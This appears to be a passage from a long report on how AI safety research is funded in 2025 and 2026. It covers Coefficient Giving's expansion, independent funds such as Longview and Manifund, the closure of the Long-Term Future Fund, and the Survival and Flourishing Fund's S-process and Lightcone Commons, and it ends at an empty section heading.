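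The comparison is also a year old. Coefficient has since set out to roughly triple its AI spending, and if the extra money goes to weaker projects, an outsider's best options now look better by comparison. But much of the new money went to strong grantees that had been short of funds, so some of the gaps the appeal described may have closed.

### Coefficient's own AI grants grew faster

While recruiting other donors, Coefficient also made many more grants with Good Ventures' money. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training more than doubled in 2025. The planned increase for 2026, about $650 million, is more than three times what outside donors gave through Coefficient to all causes in 2025.

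Coefficient Giving's funding grew faster than it had expected. In August 2026 alone, it committed slightly more than in the whole of 2025. In his March 2026 letter, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because Coefficient Giving wanted to create new organisations, which at first takes more staff time per dollar than making larger grants to existing ones.

Much of the change is in the size of grants. In 2025 the technical safety team, whose budget had more than tripled, spread $157 million over more than 200 grants, an average of under $0.8 million. The $160 million for Resolution is more than all of those grants combined. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, researches alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research's two-year grant is about half that size. The $36 million figure for it in *AI safety's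 funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) covers roughly one year.

These two grants make up almost a quarter of the $1 billion planned for 2026. A few very large grants commit a funder to the research agendas it already believes in, whereas it could support many conflicting agendas with two hundred small ones. Coefficient still makes small grants, and Berger has said it has no single theory of how to make AI go well, but a larger share of its money now depends on a few judgements being right.

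Big grants also make it harder for a grantee to diversify its funding. To get less than half of its money from Coefficient, Resolution would need more than $160 million from others over the same period. When Coefficient offers more, a grantee that wants to keep it a minority funder has to raise more elsewhere or decline part of the offer.

Good Ventures can afford to keep giving. Forbes India's *Change agents* reported in late 2025 that Moskovitz had about $11 billion and the foundation roughly $10 billion. Good Ventures' part of Coefficient's 2025 giving was about $800 million, so $21 billion would last about 26 years at that pace, even without investment growth.

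In September 2026 Coefficient said it wanted to grow quickly because AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years and a wave of new philanthropy may be coming. It wants organisations to be large enough to use the new money well by the time it arrives. This is sensible, since a research group can't hire 50 good people in a month. It also means that, for donors who arrive in 2027 or 2028, many of the groups able to absorb large gifts will be ones that Coefficient chose to expand.

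### Faster approval and Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving has also cut the number of people who check a grant, so a typical one now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff spend less time on each investigation and skip some steps, especially for projects that clearly meet their standard. The $10 million grant for Tsimerman's institute, which is meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, took 12 days from the first conversation to approval.

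Faster decisions help applicants who would otherwise wait months without pay. The shorter process also spreads decision-making a little within the organisation, because grantmakers with different views need less agreement from above. But two people can now decide a typical grant at a funder that supplies about half of the field's philanthropic money, and other funders rarely have the staff to check the same project. Nobody outside Coefficient can yet tell whether the shorter process has led to worse grants, since most of the money was paid out in 2026.

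In the same month, Coefficient started Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. *About Project Tailwind* argues that aviation has accident investigators and medicine has trial regulators, but AI had nothing like them until recently. To find founders, Coefficient is paying a bounty for successful referrals, running a network of talent scouts and holding pitch days with other organisations. It particularly hopes to attract people who work at the leading AI companies.

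The sums are large for new groups. *Open Thread 451*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes offers of up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation around it, with more for exceptional teams. Twenty million dollars for one new group would be more than the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave to all its grantees in 2025.

Tailwind will probably add new research agendas, and the founders it supports may well disagree with Coefficient's staff. But each new organisation will start with Coefficient as its main or only funder, and Coefficient has published a list of initiatives it wants. In his March letter, Berger warned against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". Tailwind will test whether Coefficient can avoid this, because founders who need $20 million have a strong reason to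 propose something from the list.

### Money, final say and judgement

The renaming brought more donors' money into causes that Coefficient supports, but in AI safety, Good Ventures' own giving has so far grown by much more. Coefficient's staff decide how to spend pooled money, while donors who take Coefficient's advice make their own decisions. Coefficient usually prefers to advise donors on AI, so some AI grants now need the agreement of someone other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

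The way Coefficient judges grants has hardly changed, because the same teams find and assess projects whichever donor pays. Working with more donors could narrow the range of projects it funds. Berger expects a natural pull towards caution as Coefficient grows and serves more people, but he wants it to keep making "occasionally weird-seeming bets". An unusual research agenda that Good Ventures would have accepted might be harder to present to 20 other donors.

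Coefficient has done more for independent judgement by funding other grantmakers and introducing donors to them. It paid some of Longview's general costs early on, and it now sends AI donors who want a pooled fund to Longview or the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Staff at both choose their own grants, so a project that Coefficient has rejected can still get money there.

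## Which other funds choose grants themselves, and what do they back?

Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Astralis Foundation, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, the GTR AI Safety Fund and Manifund all choose their own AI safety grants. By Manifund's estimates, they will give a total of $478 million in 2026, a little under half of what Coefficient plans to give. Some raise money from several donors, and others spend a fortune they already have.

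### Longview, Astralis and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

Longview mostly advises rich donors on their giving, and it runs private funds for people who contribute more than $100,000. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, its staff list many projects with help from outside experts and investigate the most promising ones in two stages. They first assess what a grant would achieve, how it might fail and what would happen without it, then try to answer any remaining questions. If at least two team members think the project is exceptional, Longview sends its donors a report that includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions. The donors decide whether to fund the project, unless Longview pays from one of its own funds.

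An unusual project therefore needs strong support from two people at Longview, not the whole team. Coefficient's faster process also depends on two people for a typical grant, so the main difference is that a Longview project usually needs a donor's support as well.

Longview put $60 million into AI safety in 2025, out of more than $75 million for all its causes. Manifund lists ten people in its AI programme and has a $200 million target for 2026, or $20 million per person. Coefficient has 43 people on its AI teams for a billion dollars, or about $23 million per person. Staff at both Manifund and Coefficient have little time for small grants.

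Astralis began with one large donor. *Astralis Foundation*, a profile on the careers site Escape the City, described it as a major European philanthropist's project with $15 million to $45 million for its first year. It now pools money from well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts no money from the big AI companies or their employees. Its main fund, Shared Horizons, funds work on AI governance outside the United States, especially in Europe and China. The head of the fund finds and assesses projects, decides on grants of $50,000 to more than $2 million, and presents recommendations to donors.

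The advertisement for that job, Astralis Foundation's *AI Governance Fund Lead*, listed building the foundation's own expertise and "reducing reliance on external recommendations" among the duties. Astralis had already raised more than $20 million from 15 donors by then, but it still relied partly on outside judgement.

By August, Astralis had raised more than $60 million in 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. Its goal for 2027 was to make $100 million in grants, which suggests it won't pay out everything it raises this year before 2027. If it pays out $60 million this year, Coefficient's share of the 2026 total rises by about one percentage point, to 55 per cent.

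JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in September 2023 and runs it with about one full-time position in total. According to a draft profile by the prediction-market company Manifold Markets (2025), its donors were people who gave between $100,000 and $10 million a year. The fund has no application form. Zhang follows the field and approaches projects, or they approach him. According to the fund's description in Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, it has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants. Those totals are probably out of date, because Manifund expects the fund to give $40 million in 2026, up from $15 million in 2025.

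### Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences and GTR

Macroscopic, the Swiss nonprofit, isn't looking for donations. It had about $200 million in assets in July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023), which uses its former name. It invested in two early Anthropic funding rounds, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, so its assets are probably much larger now. Staff find most grants through their own research and don't answer most of the proposals they receive. Macroscopic gave around $30 million in 2025. Its $100 million ceiling for 2026 covers investments as well as grants, according to Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a profile on a jobs site. Its AI safety grants that year could therefore be far smaller.

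Schmidt Sciences spends the money of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. It publishes calls for proposals, mostly for academics, and its staff run the programme with advice from a board that includes Percy Liang and Zhang. It gave $10 million to 27 projects in 2025. In 2026 it ran three calls, on trustworthy AI, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and safety among many interacting AI systems. By 1 November it had announced no winners, although it had promised decisions on two of the calls by the summer. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and its website lists no successor. Manifund's estimate of $20 million for 2026 may be too high.

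The German investor Jan Beckers pledged €50 million in September 2026, which works out at €7 million to €17 million a year. He and his sister Lisa, who manages the foundation behind the GTR AI Safety Fund, had been supporting AI safety groups since 2023. GTR prefers to fund people rather than set projects. Applicants send a proposal of one to three pages and should get a first response within 21 days. GTR has not published grant sizes or a total for 2025.

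### Manifund's regrantors

Each Manifund regrantor chooses grants from their own budget, while Manifund handles the payments and publishes the grants. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Other donors on the platform gave the rest of the roughly $6 million that moved through Manifund that year, including $1.75 million from Zhang's fund. By 1 November 2026 the platform had moved $7.05 million. For its 2026 regranting programme, Manifund wanted at least $2 million and hoped for $5 million, which would be enough to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, with $1 million left over.

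The argument for regranting is that each person knows only part of the field. A researcher may know three excellent people whom no foundation has met, so that researcher's first $100,000 can do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible for the first few grants, but after funding those three people, a regrantor has to search for candidates like everyone else. Manifund partly deals with this by giving regrantors small budgets at first and adding money for those who choose well.

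Marcus Abramovitch, one of the regrantors, now runs a separate pool called the Falcon Fund. Manifund announced that he would seek out promising people himself and give public reasons for every grant. He hoped to raise $2 million by mid-May 2026. By the end of September the fund had made five grants totaling $140,000.

Of these seven funds, only GTR and Manifund take applications all year round, and together they account for $18 million of the $478 million, less than 4 per cent. Schmidt Sciences has no AI safety call open, and the others mostly look for projects themselves. A researcher whom Coefficient has rejected can't simply send the same proposal to Longview, Macroscopic or Astralis, because someone there has to notice the work first. Demand for open calls is high. When grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed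 91, and the money covered 33.

### Who funds which research agenda

A gap in a group's budget doesn't always mean that Coefficient Giving has rejected its work. Coefficient's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by Luke Muehlhauser, appealed for more staff in May 2026. Scott Alexander, who has worked as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied that he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each, including METR and Apollo Research, and asked why they still had gaps. Muehlhauser offered four explanations. A group may be limiting how much it takes from Coefficient, and other money is scarcer. It may have a good use for more money that still falls short of Coefficient's standard. Its needs may have grown since its last grant, or it may be waiting for a review that staff have no time to do.

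The table lists funders other than Coefficient for each agenda.

| Research agenda | Other funders | Grants as evidence | What Coefficient or Good Ventures declined or underfunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical alignment and oversight | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, GTR, Manifund | Schmidt Sciences: $10m to 27 safety projects (2025). Manifund regrantors: $335,000 to Apollo Research (2023) | Too slow in 2024, by its own account. Now receives its largest grants |
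| Interpretability | Schmidt Sciences, Manifund, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Manifund regrantors: $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom (2023) | No clear gap |
| Theoretical alignment and agent foundations | Lightcone Commons, ILIAD (a small funder of foundational alignment research) | Corrigibility Research Fund, now moving to Lightcone Commons: $132,000 to eight applicants (2026) | Open Philanthropy reportedly put most agent foundations work below its standard in 2024 |
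| AI welfare | Longview, Macroscopic, Astera Institute | Manifund regrantor: $7,200 to Rob Long (2023). Longview and Macroscopic: later grants to his organisation, Eleos AI | Underfunded: Longview had $2.5m of vetted projects with no funder |
| Cooperation between AI systems | Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences | Macroscopic: $15m to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3m to a Carnegie Mellon laboratory (2021) | Unclear |
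| Work in Asia and Europe | Astralis, GTR, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Astralis: Singapore AI Safety Hub, Simon Institute. GTR: KIRA Center, Safe AI Germany | Coefficient wants European groups to have European funders |
| Advocacy for restricting or pausing AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview | Survival and Flourishing Fund: $1.6m to the Center for AI Safety's political arm (2024) | Good Ventures declines some conservative policy groups. The Center for AI Safety had no Open Philanthropy money in late 2024 |

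Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Open Philanthropy mostly declined to fund it, according to a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round who was raising money for neglected groups. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on AI systems that accept correction. It funded eight of more than 100 applicants in one round. Its $132,000 was less than a thousandth of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. Coefficient does fund some theory, because Resolution now includes Timaeus, which applies statistical theory to neural networks.

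Research on cooperation between AI systems grew mainly out of the interest of one foundation, Macroscopic, which gave $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2021. In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Google's charitable arm as partners in Schmidt Sciences' call for proposals on interacting AI systems. The partners offered up to $10 million in total and up to $1 million per project.

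Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund (cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation) ran a joint call for AI welfare research, which studies whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. After the call closed, Longview's *Digital Sentience Fund* listed about $2.5 million of vetted projects that still needed a funder. The Navigation Fund later handed its part to the Astera Institute, according to Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

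Even these few funders face disagreement about what to fund. A commenter on Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* praised Longview's AI safety fund but expected its sentience fund to do little good. He thought broad support for the field would attract people who study whether today's systems are conscious, and that few of them would work on how humanity should treat the far more numerous digital minds it might create later. The sentience fund's manager replied that he shared the commenter's long-run aim but thought broader research and a larger field were among the best ways to reach it. Because there are so few funders, the manager's view largely determines which projects get money.

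The evidence on advocacy is the weakest in the table. The Center for AI Safety's political arm works on AI policy in general, and Longview reports supporting advocacy in the United States without naming the groups. A campaign for a pause would probably have the best chance of funding from Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose stated priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI.

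European groups can also get money that doesn't appear in any of Manifund's rows. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, got its seed funding from entrepreneur Steven Schuurman's foundation and one other, which together cover its basic costs for five years. CFG's *Our funding* lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund only as a supporter of particular programmes.

### Cases where another fund moved first

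Zhang's fund was making technical grants while Open Philanthropy was struggling to hire someone to run its technical programme. Open Philanthropy then expanded quickly. In an autumn job advertisement, Open Philanthropy (2025) expected its technical grants to pass $130 million that year, and they did. Coefficient had no reason to flatter a smaller fund, so its evidence that Zhang's earlier grants were useful is more persuasive than Zhang's own account would be.

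The sums were small, though. According to an early Schmidt Sciences profile, *JueYan Zhang*, the fund had made a little over $7 million in grants since it started. Even if all of that had gone to technical research in 2024, it would have been less than a fifth of what Open Philanthropy spent on technical work that year. Outsiders can't check which projects would have been delayed without Zhang, because the fund doesn't publish a full list of its grants.

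Manifund publishes its regrants and has named the ones it is proudest of. In October 2023 Rob Long, who studies AI consciousness, wasn't sure he should ask for money. Joel Becker, a regrantor, gave him $7,200 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Neuronpedia was an idea for a game when two regrantors gave it $2,500, its first funding. It now builds interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, had a budget of $35,000 a year before regrantors gave it $38,000, its first outside funding. It now has five full-time staff, and Coefficient is among its funders.

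Other regrants on the list are weaker evidence that regrantors fund projects before other funders do. A $190,000 grant in January 2024 paid for a set of about 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge, which researchers now use to test whether they can remove such knowledge from a model. The grant was early and useful, but Manifund doesn't report whether other funders had seen the project. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their users, had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before regrantors added $335,000. Manifund admits that this case is less exciting.

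Manifund chose these examples after asking an AI model to rank all its past regrants. These and the grants to Timaeus and Joseph Bloom total about $740,000, a seventh of the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the whole programme worthwhile, because a few grants produce most of the value in this kind of giving. This argument holds only if those successes needed Manifund's money, which seems unlikely for Apollo. Long, Neuronpedia and ChinaTalk are more likely to have needed it, since the sums were too small for most foundations to bother with.

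All these funds report their own successes, but Manifund is unusual in also letting readers look up the other six-sevenths of its grants. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors. Giving What We Can, which assesses funds for ordinary donors, wanted to complete several evaluations in this area in 2026. It approached eight candidates but could not do as many evaluations as it had hoped, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

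### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017, pooled donations from anyone who wanted to give. Anyone could apply for a grant, and part-time managers, mostly people who did AI safety work themselves, chose which to fund. EA Funds, the platform that ran it, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in all. The fund was busiest in the 16 months to April 2023, when it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, or about $9 million a year (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026.

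The fund still had about $3.7 million, three years' worth of grants at the 2025 rate, so lack of money doesn't explain its closure. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), its outgoing lead wrote that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do with their time. He also blamed legal friction. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, carried the risk for every grant. Many of the grants he liked best were awkward for a charity to make because they went to individuals, for-profit companies or groups working close to politics. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself adjusting what he would consider to suit what the charity could handle. The managers chose projects without Coefficient's approval, but the charity still limited what they could choose.

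The outgoing lead disagreed with Coefficient about what the field lacks. Muehlhauser thinks money goes unspent because too few people investigate grants, and estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would direct more than $30 million in a year. The outgoing lead doubted that a shortage of evaluation time was the largest obstacle to spending billions well. He thought the field was worse at noticing important ideas that others underrate, and that full-time grantmaking wasn't a good way to develop that skill. If he is right, more staff at the existing funds will give out more money without finding many more new research agendas.

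About $2.8 million of the remaining money went to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The other roughly $0.9 million seeded the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched to replace it. Lowe Lundin, who used to lead AI grantmaking at Astralis, runs the new fund full-time. Its grants will usually be below $150,000, and it takes applications at any time. EA Funds argues that many funders decide what should exist and look for someone to build it, and that open applications find projects "nobody thought to ask for". Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient, by contrast, had closed a call for proposals so that staff could spend more time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them.

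The fund that replaced the Long-Term Future Fund had published no grants by 1 November, though it had promised a first report before the end of the year. Giving What We Can decided that its favourable view of the old fund couldn't carry over to a new team. The outgoing lead had dropped the old name for a similar reason, because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of the people who ran it.

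Longview is also closing its public fund, which had more than 2,000 donors, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026). The fund had granted only about $3.5 million since 2022. Neither closure changes Coefficient's share of the field's money much, but small donors have lost two pooled funds in one year, and individual researchers have lost a funder that considered applications from people it didn't know.

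The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the plan is no longer on its website and Manifund thinks it never happened. The AI companies' AI Safety Fund has named no new grantees since December 2025 and appears to be winding down. By contrast, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give more than four times as much in 2026 as the Long-Term Future Fund did in its best period, but it depends even more heavily on one person.

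## How do the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons combine several people's judgements?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons let a dozen or more evaluators direct donors' money without first agreeing, whereas the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund chose grants as one team. The first two use versions of the S-process, which Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

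### From valuations to grants

*SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* describes the method the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses (the S stands for "simulation"). Donors first agree on a set of evaluators, called recommenders. For each application, a recommender enters a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar and falls as the applicant gets closer to having all the money it can use. The recommenders then discuss the applications over several meetings and revise their curves.

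The donor enters similar curves for the recommenders, estimating how much good the next dollar given to each would do if that recommender allocated it. Software uses the donor's curves to divide the budget among the recommenders, and the recommenders' curves to divide their shares among applicants. The donor can try many divisions before choosing one, and can adjust the final amounts.

Applicants usually have to convince one of about 40 people, called Speculators, before the recommenders consider them. Each Speculator has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants between rounds, and more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant. Recommenders can also admit an application that no Speculator has backed. They sometimes value a group less than the Speculators did. In 2025 Speculators gave the Center for AI Safety $434,000, but the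 recommenders later put its grant at $289,000. The fund counts the difference as extra spending.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders don't vote. According to its *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021), the fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them merely accept.

### An example with two evaluators

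Suppose a donor has $200,000 and asks two evaluators, Ana and Ben, to assess three applicants. Each applicant can use up to $100,000 and, for simplicity, gets the same value from every dollar up to that limit. Ana and Ben score the value of a dollar to each applicant as follows.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Testing group | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Training programme | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

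A donor who followed the average would fund the testing group and the training programme but not the theory group. In the S-process, a donor who trusts Ana and Ben equally gives each of them $100,000 to direct. Ana spends hers on the theory group and Ben spends his on the training programme. The theory group is fully funded, although Ben thinks the grant is worthless.

The testing group has the highest average score but gets nothing, because it is each evaluator's second choice. Whether the donor has done well depends on what Ana knows. If a dollar to the theory group is worth either 12 or nothing, and a dollar to the testing group is worth 7, the donor does better by following Ana when her chance of being right is above about 58 per cent (7 in 12). That is plausible if she knows the theory group's work and Ben doesn't, but less so if they know the same facts and she is just more optimistic.

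If the donor trusted only Ben, Ben would direct all $200,000 to the training programme and the testing group, regardless of Ana's enthusiasm. An unusual project therefore needs an evaluator who strongly supports it and a donor who trusts that evaluator.

The fund also has a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of all the evaluators' curves. If the donor in the example let it allocate another $100,000, the testing group would get the money.

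The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists some grants that came mainly from one track's recommenders and others that came mainly from the average. PIBBSS, a research group, was due to receive $1.014 million, of which $1.002 million came from the three recommenders in the Freedom Track and none came from the average. The AI & Democracy Foundation got its whole $195,000 from the three recommenders in the Fairness Track. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the average. The fund publishes totals for each track but not for each person, so outsiders can't tell whether one recommender or all three backed PIBBSS.

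### The 2026 main round

Applications for the 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and the fund published its recommendations on 30 September. Manifund reports that, after some revisions, the recommendations came to $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organisations. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million.

Tallinn's contribution is almost the same as the $34.33 million the fund recommended in 2025, when he was the only donor, so Moskovitz's money seems to have added to Tallinn's rather than replaced it. The number of grants rose from 88 to 115, and the average grant rose from about $390,000 to $550,000, which means that much of the new money went into making grants larger.

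The Survival and Flourishing Fund had rounds with more than one donor before 2026, although Manifund describes that year's round as the first. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) announced a round with Tallinn and the Navigation Fund's donor, Jed McCaleb, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund later said that round had three donors. Moskovitz is the first donor to join Tallinn since at least 2023, and he is paying for nearly half of the 2026 round.

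The main round has a Main Track with six recommenders, and Freedom and Fairness Tracks with three each. Shapira (2026), a Main Track recommender, explained in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that the Freedom Track looks for ways to avoid concentrating authority and to protect individual liberties. The Fairness Track looks for ways to use AI to help people with little power. The forecasts for 2026 come from the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

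| Who directed the money | 2025 forecast, $ million | 2025 result, $ million | 2026 forecast, $ million | 2026 result, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | 3.58 | None | 10.40 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.33 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

In 2025 the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, almost eight times the top of their forecast. Recommenders in any track can support any application, and applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from the whole round. The track totals mostly reflect how much the donors trusted each group of recommenders.

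In 2026, three people directed 49 per cent of the money, and the six on the Main Track directed 21 per cent. If the recommenders within each track had equal shares, and the money from the average is credited equally to all twelve, the round was about as concentrated as one with eight equal evaluators. Unequal shares within a track would lower that number. Manifund doesn't break down the tracks by donor, so it isn't clear whether Tallinn, Moskovitz or both favoured the Freedom Track.

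The fund changes some of its recommenders from year to year, which gives different research agendas a chance to find a supporter. None of the three Main Track recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) is among the four named for 2025, but Nell Watson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track in both years.

### Moskovitz's money in other people's hands

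Because the fund's recommenders don't work for Moskovitz, his money can reach research that Coefficient has rejected. In 2025, recommenders gave $244,000 of Tallinn's money to two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network and another $140,000 of it to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. Open Philanthropy had reportedly judged most work of this kind to be below its standard. If the 2026 recommenders had similar tastes, Moskovitz is now paying for research that his usual grantmakers would mostly turn down.

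Moskovitz's gifts to this round and to Lightcone Commons are small compared with the rest of his giving. They equal about 3 per cent of what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026. Muehlhauser estimates that one new grantmaker at Coefficient would direct about the same amount in a year. Moskovitz also decides how far to trust each recommender, so he still controls whose judgements guide these gifts.

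The fund also helps grantees find other donors. In 2025 about $9.7 million of its recommendations, or 28 per cent, were matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the grantee raises money elsewhere. The software gave a higher value to applicants who accepted such terms. FAR.AI had to attract outside donations to receive $719,000 of the $919,000 recommended for it. The fund also re-ran the 2025 simulation with larger budgets, including one $5 million larger, and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*. A donor with no staff could use this list to see which projects twelve evaluators would have supported next.

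*SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by a former recommender, calls the process slow and unpleasant for applicants and recommenders. Applicants in 2026 did wait more than five months for an answer. The post describes the grants as "moderately good", probably achieving over half the value that a better system could achieve with the same budget, but it approves of having several evaluators compete to persuade the donors.

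### Grants that evaluators supported but the fund didn't make

In 2026, Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, did not facilitate some grants that evaluators wanted. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted this on 9 September and acknowledged that the round had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". Manifund doesn't report how many grants this affected or how much they were worth.

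The company has said it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. It also won't recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. Few people would object to the first rule, but the second is harder to apply. It is unlikely to affect research on topics such as interpretability, but it could easily affect campaigns for a pause, which have few likely funders besides Tallinn.

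On 3 October the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the theory of AI alignment. It said it had learned of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", and that the donors would not pay the rest of the grant. He had already received a grant from a Speculator. Manifund doesn't give the size of the withdrawn grant. The round's total fell by $1.45 million in the first half of October, but that probably includes other changes.

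Wentworth's research had broad support in the previous round, when the Main and Freedom Tracks directed $108,000 and $120,000 to him and the average added $30,000. The fund withdrew the new grant because of his public statements, and did not claim that his research had become less useful. A donor may reasonably refuse to be associated with someone, but this means that evaluators' support doesn't guarantee payment, even after the fund has announced a grant.

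To deal with disputed grants, the company formed an advisory panel of nine outside organisations. It asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and either give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The company has since explained that the panel can't approve or veto anything, and that the company's earlier messages had wrongly suggested it could.

The company has named four of the nine: the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The first three received recommendations totalling almost $2 million in 2025. Such groups give well-informed opinions, but they may compete for the same money as the projects they review. The other five remain anonymous, so applicants can't tell whether a rival commented on their work.

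### How far donors and administrators can still say no

Donors have always kept the final say in the S-process. They can make grants that the process did not endorse, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. Tallinn made one such grant to MIT, and the fund included it in the total for that round.

When one donor refuses a project, another donor in the round can still pay for it, but a refusal by the administrators applies to every donor. The donors could still pay the project directly, but they would have to know about it and handle the contract themselves, which most people use a fund to avoid. So adding Moskovitz as a donor alongside Tallinn gives applicants some protection against either donor's objections, but none against the administrators'.

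### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 as a platform that any approved donor can use. Donors and evaluators each submit a funding order, which lists projects by priority and how much each should get before money goes to the next (Habryka, 2026). Donors can also delegate some or all of their budget to evaluators they trust by including them in their order. They can join or leave without committing money in advance.

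When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a donor with $2 million wants a project to receive up to $100,000, and a donor with $1 million wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger donor pays about $67,000 and the smaller one $33,000. The smaller donor then pays the other $50,000. This rule makes it easy to work out what happens when someone changes their mind. It also gives donors a reason to leave out a project they expect others to fund, since they can then spend their share on something else. Donors can see one another's choices and revise their own, and the round ends only when everyone approves the result, which limits this behaviour but doesn't prevent it.

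For Lightcone Commons, Habryka dropped the Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks, bonus for matching pledges and compulsory meetings. Evaluators can stick to subjects they know and don't have to look at every application. This probably suits specialists, but a project outside everyone's speciality could go unread.

Fifteen people had agreed to evaluate the first round by 1 November, including Scott Alexander, Lowe Lundin of the Transformative AI Fund, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of advanced AI. Some, such as Alexander and Mowshowitz, have also been recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Donors can bring in their own evaluators, but Habryka chooses all the others, which gives him considerable influence over which views donors hear.

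Donors pay a fee of 5 per cent on top of their grants, with 3 per cent going to the platform and 2 per cent to the evaluators whose advice they followed. Large donors pay less. At full rates, $45 million of grants would bring in $2.25 million, including $900,000 for evaluators, or an average of $60,000 each. The fee gives evaluators a good incentive to advise donors well, but it also rewards them for favouring projects that the richest donors already like. That could make them less independent of Tallinn and Moskovitz than unpaid or salaried evaluators would be.

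### Vetoes and quick grants on the platform

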